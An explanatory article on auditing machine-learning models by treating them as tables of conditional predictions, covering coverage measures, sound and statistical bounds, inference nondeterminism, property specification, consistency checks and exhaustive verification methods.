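# Auditing a learned model by enumerating its conditional predictions

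## What it means to list a model's predictions, and why it is hard

A learned model is a function whose parameters, or weights, come from running a training algorithm on data. It takes an input, such as a loan application, an image or the beginning of a sentence, and returns a value, a label or a set of probabilities. Auditing the model means checking statements about what it returns. An auditor can read the code of ordinary software, but this helps little with a neural network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aviation, rail and car engineers, points out that most inputs run through the same code and that the behaviour depends on the combined effect of all the parameters. The auditor can still describe the model by what it returns for each input.

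### The model as a table

A model's predictions can be thought of as a table with one row for every possible input. Each row holds a conditional prediction, which is the model's output given that input. The input domain is the set of inputs that the auditor makes claims about. A property is a precise condition that all predictions for inputs in the domain, or a stated share of them, must satisfy. A violation is a prediction that fails this condition.

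A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short groups of letters. Each row of its table is a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes this table as a function that maps each sequence of up to K tokens to a distribution over a vocabulary of T tokens. T and K are finite, so the table is too. To produce a longer response, the model draws a token from one row, appends it to the text, and moves to the row for the longer text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

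Language models used to be tables. N-gram models stored the probabilities of the next word for each short run of preceding words. Modelling ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes potentially 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters, so these models kept only the runs that occurred in the training text and used shorter runs for everything else. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, replaced the table with a neural network that computes the next-word probabilities for any run on demand and gives similar probabilities after similar words. This greatly improved prediction, but it also meant that nobody writes the table out.

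It is possible to list every prediction of a tiny model. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like network, with a window of three digits, on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones. They then got a complete description of its predictions by querying it with all 14 possible prompts (two of length one, four of length two, and eight of length three). By multiplying the resulting 14-by-14 matrix by itself many times, they could compute how often each three-digit string would turn up if the model ran indefinitely. They found a strong bias towards the strings that appeared in training.

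### When a formula can replace the table

Some models need no listing. Suppose a lender scores applications on 20 yes/no features, with xᵢ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications but only 21 numbers in the formula. An auditor can find the highest possible score by adding all the positive weights to b, and can tell whether owning a car ever lowers the score by checking the sign of one weight. A formula like this is a closed form, meaning that one can read the model's behaviour over all inputs from it without running the model case by case. Delseny and colleagues list linear models as easily interpretable largely for this reason, but note in the same table that they perform poorly on complex or high-dimensional problems.

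Neural networks do better on those problems because they are nonlinear. A common source of nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A single ReLU neuron therefore has two linear pieces, one flat and one sloped. A network feeds weighted sums of many such neurons into another layer of neurons, and so on. Weighted sums and compositions of piecewise-linear maps are also piecewise linear, so every ReLU network is too, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes. Such a network is linear inside each of many regions and changes slope at their borders.

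Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has two linear pieces. Subtracting 1 and applying the same two units again gives ||x| − 1|, a W-shaped curve with four pieces. As layers are added, the number of activation regions (sets of inputs on which the same ReLUs are on) can grow exponentially with depth.

A formula for the whole map does exist. The textbook proves that any continuous piecewise-linear map built from n linear functions equals a maximum of minima of those functions. For the W-shaped curve it is

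||x| − 1| = max( x − 1, −x − 1, min(1 + x, 1 − x) ).

That is usable, but the proof allows for as many as 2ⁿ minima, about 10³⁰ for a map with a hundred linear functions. Worse, writing the formula down requires first finding all n functions, which is most of the listing that a closed form should avoid.

Current language models are usually not even piecewise linear. Their last step is the softmax, which turns a list of scores z into probabilities:

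pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

With two candidate tokens, raising the score gap from 0 to 2 lifts the leading token's softmax probability from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another ten points. Transformers, the architecture behind most of these models, also apply softmax inside each attention layer, where it sets how much each position in the text draws on the others. So a transformer with ReLU units still has regions, but the function it computes is curved within them. Many later transformers have also dropped ReLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) describes the replacements: smooth functions such as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and gated units that multiply two projections of the input together. With smooth units, there are no borders between regions and no linear formula on each side.

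Expert routing brings borders back in a nastier form. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer contains M subnetworks, or experts. For each input x it computes a score zᵢ(x) for every expert, keeps the set S of the k highest, and blends only those experts' outputs Eᵢ(x):

f(x) = Σ over i in S of [ exp(zᵢ(x)) / Σ over j in S of exp(zⱼ(x)) ] · Eᵢ(x)

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyse the resulting geometry in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. The choice of S divides the layer's input space into cells. The map is smooth inside each cell and jumps at the border, where the k-th score and the next one tie, so two arbitrarily close inputs can get substantially different outputs. The borders have zero volume, so a random input almost never lies exactly on one. But Tran Huu and colleagues prove that a path drifting randomly away from a starting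 input eventually crosses a border with probability one. An auditor who has checked one input therefore cannot assume that its near neighbours behave almost the same.

### How many rows

If no formula covers all the rows at once, the obvious alternative is to compute each one. Whether that is possible depends almost entirely on the input domain. The times below assume a million rows per second, which is optimistic for a large model.

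| Input domain | Rows | Time to list |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of up to three binary digits | 14 | none to speak of |
| 20 yes/no features | 1,048,576 | about 1 second |
| Two-token prompts, vocabulary of 50,000 | 2.5 billion | about 42 minutes |
| 20-token prompts, same vocabulary | about 10⁹⁴ | about 3 × 10⁸⁰ years |

The table for two-token contexts is already awkward to store, though it is possible. Each row holds 50,000 probabilities, so the full table has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ entries, or 250 terabytes at two bytes each. Every extra token multiplies the table's size by 50,000, so no improvement in hardware would make it possible to store the table for twenty tokens, which is roughly one sentence. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10⁹⁶³², compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text.

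Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has too many possible inputs for evaluators to understand it completely through queries alone, so they have to rely on heuristics to pick the inputs that seem relevant.

### What share of the table an audit has covered

An auditor who has checked part of the table will want to report how much they checked, but people use "coverage" for quite different measures of this.

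Input coverage is the share of the input domain that the auditor checked. For the lender's model, checking 10,000 of the 1,048,576 possible applications gives just under 1%. Probability coverage weights each input by how often it is assumed to occur, so it requires an input distribution. Because real applicants resemble each other, the same 10,000 applications might account for 90% of those the lender receives. With a language model, an auditor can also measure probability coverage over the responses to a single prompt. If the auditor lists fifty responses whose probabilities add up to 0.7, the coverage is 70%, however many other responses are possible.

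Structural coverage measures how much of some internal or combinatorial structure the tests exercised, regardless of the size of the domain. The 20 features form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of values, and fewer than a dozen well-chosen applications contain all 760 combinations. Those applications give 100% structural coverage but only about 0.001% input coverage. For neural networks, the best-known version is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, trace it to code coverage in software testing, which counts the statements or decisions that a test suite has run. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any image runs 100% of a network's code. Ahuja and colleagues cite evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage are more likely to reveal wrong classifications.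 Neuron coverage is therefore a reasonable guide for finding faults, but tests can activate every neuron at some point and the network can still fail on most combinations of active neurons.

"Coverage" has yet another meaning in conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of candidate answers instead of one. There, it is how often the set contains the true answer.

### Sound bounds and confidence bounds

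Auditors who cannot check every row usually report a bound, for instance that at most one prediction in a thousand violates the property. How much to trust that bound depends on how they obtained it.

A sound bound is certain to hold, given the stated model and property. Take |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, but this bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Delseny and colleagues describe a family of verification methods like this as sound but incomplete, because they overestimate the inputs' possible effects and so leave some true properties unproved.

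A confidence bound comes from random samples, through a procedure that is wrong at most a stated share of the time. If 3,000 independent draws from the input distribution turn up no violation, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%. The remaining 5% allows for unlucky draws but not for a wrong input distribution, and auditors often have to guess that distribution. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, remarks that the distribution of prompts is never fully known, because it represents the behaviour of future users.

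Sound bounds assume that the model in the proof is the model in use, which may not be true. Engineers often store a network's weights at lower precision before installing it on its final hardware, and Delseny and colleagues warn that a proven property may no longer hold after this change.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with output access submits inputs and sees only outputs. For a language model, each output is a single draw from a row, so the auditor never sees the row itself. A response with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws, on average, to appear once. Probability access also gives the auditor the probabilities of outputs, so they can read that figure directly without waiting for the response to occur. Weight access gives the auditor the parameters, which let them compute any row and reason about many rows together.

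The literature more often speaks of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "grey-box" for any limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities or the activations of hidden neurons. They report that outside evaluators of the leading models often get only black-box access. Developers have a reason to withhold even probabilities, because an outsider can use enough of them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

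One advantage of output access is that its results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues. The weights alone don't include any filters the developer has placed around the model.

### Ways to avoid listing every row

One way to make listing possible is to shrink the domain. A form with twenty boxes is small enough, and so is a fixed prompt with a few slots to fill. Restricting free text to sensible sentences still leaves too many contexts to list. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) notes that only a small number b of words can validly follow a word like "cat", which cuts the number of contexts from about Tᴷ to about T × bᴷ⁻¹. If b were 100, the 20-token table would shrink from 10⁹⁴ rows to 5 × 10⁴², and the audit would no longer support any claim about ungrammatical prompts.

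Another approach is to group inputs so that one calculation determines whether the property holds for a whole group. In ReLU networks, the activation regions are natural groups. In other cases, the groups can be very hard to define. Delseny and colleagues give the example of inputs made of pixels.

Sampling works for a table of any size, because the precision of a confidence bound depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of rows. It estimates the rate of violations under the assumed input distribution. It doesn't show what any particular unsampled row contains, and a sample of n draws will usually miss violations that occur at a rate well below 1/n.

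The remaining way is to derive a sound bound for many rows from the weights, without computing the rows one by one. This requires access to the weights, and the slack that turned a true maximum of 1 into a bound of 2 tends to build up from layer to layer. Delseny and colleagues found in 2021 that most published work of this kind dealt with small networks, and that the bounds could become too loose to be informative on deep ones.

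## Stating what is to be checked

The claim "the assistant doesn't leak email addresses" is too vague to check. An auditor first has to specify the exact object under audit, the input domain, the input distribution (if the claim needs one), and the property with its threshold for passing. The object might be a particular weights file run at temperature 1 with the company's system prompt. The domain might be 5,000 customer questions, all equally likely. The property might be that a response contains no email address except the company's own, with a pass if at most one response in 10,000 violates this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that neural components in vehicles and robots have a document stating the conditions each component assumes, such as sensor quality, and what its outputs should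 satisfy under those conditions.

### The object is more than the weights

A language model's weights produce only the scores zⱼ that go into the softmax. The decoding rule turns these scores into text, usually after dividing them by a temperature T:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

At T = 1 this is the plain softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Temperature zero means always taking the top token, called greedy decoding. Some rules also drop unlikely tokens; top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most likely. A response with a probability of one in a million under plain sampling may be impossible under top-k, so an audit of one rule doesn't carry over to the other. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for computing sound bounds on the probability that a response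 satisfies a property. The method works with any of these decoding rules, but only if the rule stays the same throughout generation.

The system prompt, which is the developer's text placed before the user's, is also part of what is being checked, because the model's predictions are conditioned on it. So is the limit on response length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and changed only this limit. Accuracy was 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, because the shorter limit cut off every response.

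Other settings are easy to miss. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights with greedy decoding on several inference engines, the programs that execute a model. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.47% on GSM8K in the reference engine and 61.87% in Ollama. They traced much of this gap to two Ollama defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalised repetition. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points, and turning off the penalty in a separate test raised it by 11.67.

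### Why the same prompt can give different predictions

Fixing all these settings doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the fastest order depends partly on how many requests the hardware is processing together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied, and the model then predicts all later tokens from a different text.

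Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show the most probable next word changing between two runs of the same prompt. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together), always with greedy decoding. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, on identical hardware.

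On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many requests other users are sending. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". If the second wording had been a violation, an auditor who ran the prompt once would have had a 99.2% chance of missing it.

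Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab argues that in language models the cause is varying batch size instead, since the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time. When the company used routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for its explanation in that setup, but batch size can't be the only cause of variation, because Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time and still saw scores vary between runs in some engines. In one engine, LMDeploy, they found that parallel threads raced to break exact ties between tokens.

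Changes in the text are much more common than changes in the score. When Verma switched between two implementations of attention inside the same engine, 55.1% of responses to 256 maths problems changed, while accuracy went from 90.2% to 92.6%, a difference too small to rank the implementations on that many problems. Repeated runs with the same implementation differed in under 1% of cases. An auditor who only needs an average score can often tolerate the variation between implementations, but one who claims that a particular response never occurs can't.

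### What to record

Pape and colleagues recommend different records depending on how much of the system the auditor controls. The table combines their advice with additions from Verma.

| How the auditor runs the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| On their own hardware | Engine and version, exact weights and number format, hardware, prompt template, decoding settings, length limit, batch policy, attention implementation, cache state |
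| Through a provider's interface | Provider, exact model name, date, every request setting, any version fingerprint in the reply |
| Through a service that routes requests between providers | Service and version, routing policy, provider and model chosen for each request, retries and fallbacks |

The auditor should also keep every prompt and raw output, because a violation may not reappear on a second run. If token probabilities are available, they can also record the gap between the top two tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes changes in the predicted token under batching to close top scores, so a small gap marks a prediction that could change on another run.

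Yuan and colleagues suggest either using 32-bit arithmetic for a single greedy run or doing several random runs and reporting the mean with error bars. Repeating runs measures the variation within one engine, but as Pape and colleagues point out, it can't remove a systematic difference between engines. Some engines, including SGLang, also offer a deterministic mode (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). These modes are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. And if customers use the ordinary mode, an audit of the deterministic one covers a slightly different system from the one they use.

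### Kinds of property

Some properties must hold for every input. Write D for the input domain, f(x) for the prediction on input x, and φ for the test that a prediction must pass:

for every x in D, φ(x, f(x)) is true

For the lender's scoring model, φ might require that no applicant with a clean payment record falls in the lowest band. This requirement does not depend on an input distribution. One violation refutes the claim, but passing checks establish it only if they cover the whole domain or the auditor has a proof that covers the remaining inputs.

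A weaker property allows failures up to a rate ε:

Pr( response y to input x fails φ ) ≤ ε

Here x comes from the input distribution and y from the model's distribution of responses to x. The requirement that at most one customer question in 10,000 produces a leak has this form, and a random sample can support it with a confidence bound. The auditor also has to decide whether the limit applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately. Suppose that 999 prompts never produce a violation and one always does. The average rate is 0.1%, which passes a 1% limit, but that one prompt fails 100% of the time. Suresh and colleagues work prompt by prompt. The probability that a response to prompt x satisfies the property is

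P(x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · 1[s satisfies the property]

where the sum runs over all complete responses s, and the last factor is 1 or 0. In their experiments, they call a prompt risky once they have proved that more than 10% of responses to it violate the property.

Relational properties compare several predictions:

if R(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) must hold

One example is monotonicity. If two loan applications are identical except that the second applicant owns a home, the second score must be at least as high. Another is invariance to rewording, which requires two phrasings of the same question to get the same answer, or numerical answers within a tolerance δ:

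if x′ is a rewording of x, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Checking relations between predictions can mean listing more cases than there are inputs. The lender's 1,048,576 possible applications form 524,288 pairs that differ only in home ownership, but about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs in total. When testing whether new wording changes a language model's output, the auditor should also submit the original prompt twice. Otherwise, they may blame the wording for a difference that batching caused.

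Lastly, some properties can be checked on every prefix of a response, meaning the text up to each token:

s satisfies the property if φ(s₁…sᵢ) is true for every i

An auditor checking that "the response never contains this password" can discard all continuations of a prefix that contains the password, because no continuation can remove it. If the property is "the response ends with a safety warning", the auditor can't discard an unfinished response that lacks a warning, because one may still follow. Suresh and colleagues handle such cases by accepting every prefix that could still satisfy the property and testing the text when it is complete.

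### Checking answers that nobody can mark

All of this assumes that someone can tell a violation from a correct prediction. For many inputs, nobody knows the right answer, or finding it for each one would be too expensive. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the expected output.

An auditor can check a relational property without knowing the correct answers, because the property only specifies how two answers should relate. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labelled a photograph "white shark" and the same photograph flipped left to right "washbasin". Flipping shouldn't change the label, so the auditor can tell that at least one answer is wrong without labelling the picture. Similarly, if someone adds an object to a scene without covering anything, an object detector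 should count more objects than before.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a broken relation shows that there is a fault but not where it is, because both answers may be wrong, as Ahuja and colleagues note. Second, the relation itself may be wrong. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a relation that requires the label to stay the same would count a correct classifier as faulty.

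Forecasting is a natural use for relational checks, since the answers lie in the future. Suppose that a forecaster gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.5 and P(A and B) = 0.4. The product rule demands

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

so the three forecasts can't all be right. A joint probability of 0.3 would fix the problem, but so would P(A) = 0.8, or P(B given A) = 2/3. The check can't tell which number is wrong.

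Anyone who can bet against the forecaster at its own odds can profit from the inconsistency. The bettor sells the forecaster a $1 bet on "A and B" for $0.40 and spends $0.30 of that on a bet that pays $0.50 if A happens. The bettor also agrees to pay $0.50 for a $1 bet on B, which is called off if A doesn't happen. If A doesn't happen, the bettor owes nothing and keeps the remaining $0.10. If A happens, the $0.50 winnings pay for the bet on B, which then pays exactly what the bettor owes on "A and B", so the bettor still keeps the $0.10.

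*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score. The score is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee in an imagined market whose prices shift as the bettor trades. A check fails when the score reaches 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. By the paper's formula, the forecasts of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 score about 0.011, so they narrowly fail. The threshold is a judgement call, but some tolerance is necessary, because a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next isn't seriously flawed.

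They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. They combined these into sets of logically related questions, with 500 sets for each of ten checks, and the forecaster answered every question in a separate query. They tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, although the most expensive one answered only 50 sets per check. The table gives results for five of the checks. F is the forecast, and each pair of numbers gives the result for the market questions first and the news questions second. The last column is the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so a positive number means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

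| Check | Rule | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Rewording | F(A) = F(A reworded) | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conjunction | F(A and B) within the limits that F(A) and F(B) allow | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Product rule | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

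These models date from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The correlations are more interesting, though they rest on a small group of forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. General ability may explain part of the correlation, but error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with forecasting error at only 0.55 and 0.38, well below the figures for the product rule. The negation check was close to useless as a sign of accuracy, because its correlations had opposite signs on the two sets of questions.

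Consistency doesn't prove accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks, though it fails the product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. Another forecaster could pass all ten checks by giving coherent probabilities for a world quite unlike ours. Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by replacing its forecasts with nearby ones that were more consistent. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but they weren't reliably more accurate or better on other checks. Training a model to pass consistency checks may therefore weaken whatever connection the checks had with accuracy.

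### When an exact property misses what was meant

An auditor can define a property exactly and still check the wrong thing. The method of Suresh and colleagues needs a test φ that a computer can decide for any text. A test for a known email address is close to what people mean by a leak. No comparably close test exists for toxic language, so auditors tend to use a classifier. A sound bound on toxicity is then a bound on how often the classifier labels text toxic. Applying the classifier to every prefix can also fail a response that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. This happens if the classifier flags the text up to the end of the quotation, even if it would have passed the whole response.

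Errors in the judge can distort an estimate badly when violations are rare. If a share v of responses are real violations, and the judge misses a share m of those and wrongly flags a share a of the harmless ones, it flags

v(1 − m) + (1 − v)a

With v = 1%, m = 20% and a = 2%, the judge flags 2.78% of responses, and about 71% of those are false alarms. If we can prove that the judge flags at most 0.1% of responses, then at most 0.1% / (1 − m) of responses are real violations, or 0.125% here. But m usually comes from a sample of human-labelled responses. The bound on real violations is then no longer sound, and it assumes that the judge misses violations at the same rate in the audit as in the sample.

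Simple judges make mistakes too. Verma scored the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's responses to the GSM8K test questions with three rules for picking out the final answer. Taking the last number in the text gave an accuracy of 90.37%, requiring the number to follow a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases gave 54.59%.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends comparing an automatic judge's labels with independent ones, and rerunning the judge on the same responses and on versions with irrelevant changes, such as different formatting. Auditors have to compare the labels response by response. If the judge and the human labellers each flag 50 of 1,000 responses but have only 10 flagged responses in common, their rates are both 5% even though they disagree about 80 responses. Auditors also have to validate the judge again whenever they replace the model behind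 it.

Even with a perfect judge, the model property being checked may not be the one people care about. Zheng and colleagues argue that a verified model property gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system. For the lender, even if someone proves that the score never falls when income rises, a higher income could still lead to a worse loan, because a separate program may set the interest rate.

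## Listing every input, or a designed subset

The most direct audit runs the model on every input in the domain. If every prediction satisfies the property, the property holds. The auditor needs only output access, and can save the predictions to check relational properties later or calculate the exact violation rate under a new input distribution. The result depends on the domain containing every input that matters and on the deployed model giving the same predictions as the audited one. If the model can give different predictions for the same input, one run per input isn't enough.

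### Domains small enough to list

Listing every possible input to the lender's form, which has 20 yes/no features, takes about a second at a million predictions per second. Some inputs that look continuous can also be listed in full, because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. A single 32-bit number has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, which take about 72 minutes to run at the same rate. Two such numbers have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take about 585,000 years.

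Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, made a larger continuous domain listable by rounding the inputs. They studied networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its decision rule was originally a two-gigabyte lookup table, which earlier researchers had compressed into 45 small neural networks. Jia and Rinard trained two similar networks on a table they generated themselves, and added a step in front that replaces each sensor reading with the nearest value in the table. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles to the other aircraft, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, so the number of possible inputs is

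32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

On one processor core, running all the inputs took 0.384 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 0.866 seconds for one with seven hidden layers of 100. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses ranges of inputs, took 0.622 and 171 seconds to check a single safety property. Listing every input also gives exact error counts. The larger network recommends the same action as the table in 98.54% of states and differs in about 12,600.

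These guarantees apply only to the network with its rounding step. Rounding makes the advice jump when a reading crosses the midpoint between two table values, and Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations to argue that these jumps are acceptable. Rounding also changes which inputs matter for a property. With 41 evenly spaced angles from −π to π, a reading of −0.4 radians rounds to −0.47, so a property about angles between −0.4 and −0.14 also depends on a table value outside that range.

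The predictions include any rounding errors in the program's arithmetic, which many verifiers ignore, because they come from running the program itself. Jia and Rinard ran it on a workstation, so for a real aircraft the auditor would have to repeat the listing on the flight computer or an accurate simulation of it. Researchers have also listed every input of a small transformer, as a baseline for shorter proofs derived from its weights.

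### Decision diagrams

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, which is too many to list. An auditor with access to the model's weights can sometimes get the answers a full list would give by converting the network into a decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one input bit at a time and ends in the model's output.

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with three yes/no inputs that outputs 1 when

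1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Suppose the diagram tests C first. If C is 0, the output is 1 when A = 1 and equals B when A = 0. If C is 1, the output is 0 when A = 0 and equals B when A = 1. The two paths on which the output equals B can share one node.

To count the inputs that give 1, we work backwards. The B node leads to 1 for one of B's two values. When C is 0, both inputs with A = 1 give 1, whatever B is, and one more gives 1 through the B node. When C is 1, only one input gives 1, also through the B node. The total is four of the eight inputs. Sharing the B node saves little work here, but in a larger diagram one node can stand for a very large number of partly filled-in inputs, and the count still takes only one pass through the nodes.

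Shi and colleagues converted a small image network in this way. It had two convolution layers and a single output neuron, all with yes/no outputs, and it told handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy. The exact diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. They used it to find three pixels that decide the label of one test image. If those three are white, the network answers "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels are, which is a proof about 2²⁵³ images. It also revealed a violation, because they could fill in the remaining pixels to look like a one and the network would still answer "zero".

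They then compared two networks that told ones from twos with similar accuracy, 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ images, flipping the first network's label took 11.77 pixel changes, and flipping the second's took 3.62. For the test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. The first network still needed more changes, but the gap was much smaller because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ images are noise that no user would submit, so an exact average over every possible input can be a poor guide to typical ones.

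The diagram is hard to build. In the worst case, the number of nodes needed for a single neuron with n inputs grows like 2^(n/2). For a neuron with 256 inputs, Shi and colleagues found that rounding the weights to two digits kept accuracy at 98.6%, but with five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the network's structure to build the diagram block by block, but it too handles only binarized networks, in which weights and neuron outputs take only two values.

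### Counting violations without a diagram

Another option is to write the network and the violation as one logical formula and have a program count the inputs that satisfy it. This is called model counting, because logicians call a solution to a formula a "model". For a binarized network, the formula might describe all images that differ from a given photograph in at most a few pixels but get a different label.

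Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of solutions in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. Their program repeatedly adds a constraint that the number of ones among some randomly chosen bits must have a randomly chosen parity (odd or even). Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. When few enough remain, the program lists them and doubles their number once for each constraint. If 12 solutions remain after 30 constraints, the estimate is 12 × 2³⁰, or about 13 billion.

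With Yang and colleagues' settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% probability. This confidence bound holds equally well for very rare violations because the randomness comes from the constraints rather than from a sample of inputs. If one input in 10²⁰ is a violation, random sampling will almost certainly never find one, but a counter that finishes will still estimate the number to within the same factor, with the same probability.

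Counting programs often fail to finish, even on small networks. Yang and colleagues tested 960 queries about small binarized networks, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool. Their program produced a count for 832, and a separate checker confirmed the supporting certificates for 827. Ganak, a program that counts exactly, finished 424. The certificates are useful because verification programs have bugs. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers, and their own checking process revealed a subtle error in their solver.

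Success on one set of networks doesn't guarantee success on another. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that checking networks that use low-precision arithmetic is PSPACE-hard when the property being checked is a statement about strings of bits. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can be fast on all such networks.

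### Grids over continuous inputs

Suppose that an input can be any real number between 0 and 1, and the auditor lists the predictions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, a test checks one specific input and not the whole set of allowed inputs. Three ReLU neurons are enough to hide a violation between the grid points:

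f(x) = 20·ReLU(x − 0.30) − 40·ReLU(x − 0.35) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.40)

This function is 0 at all eleven points of the grid, but it rises to 1 at x = 0.35.

A bound on the slope closes the gap. Suppose that the prediction changes by at most L per unit of x and that the grid points are a distance h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of a grid point g, so

|f(x) − f(g)| ≤ L × h/2

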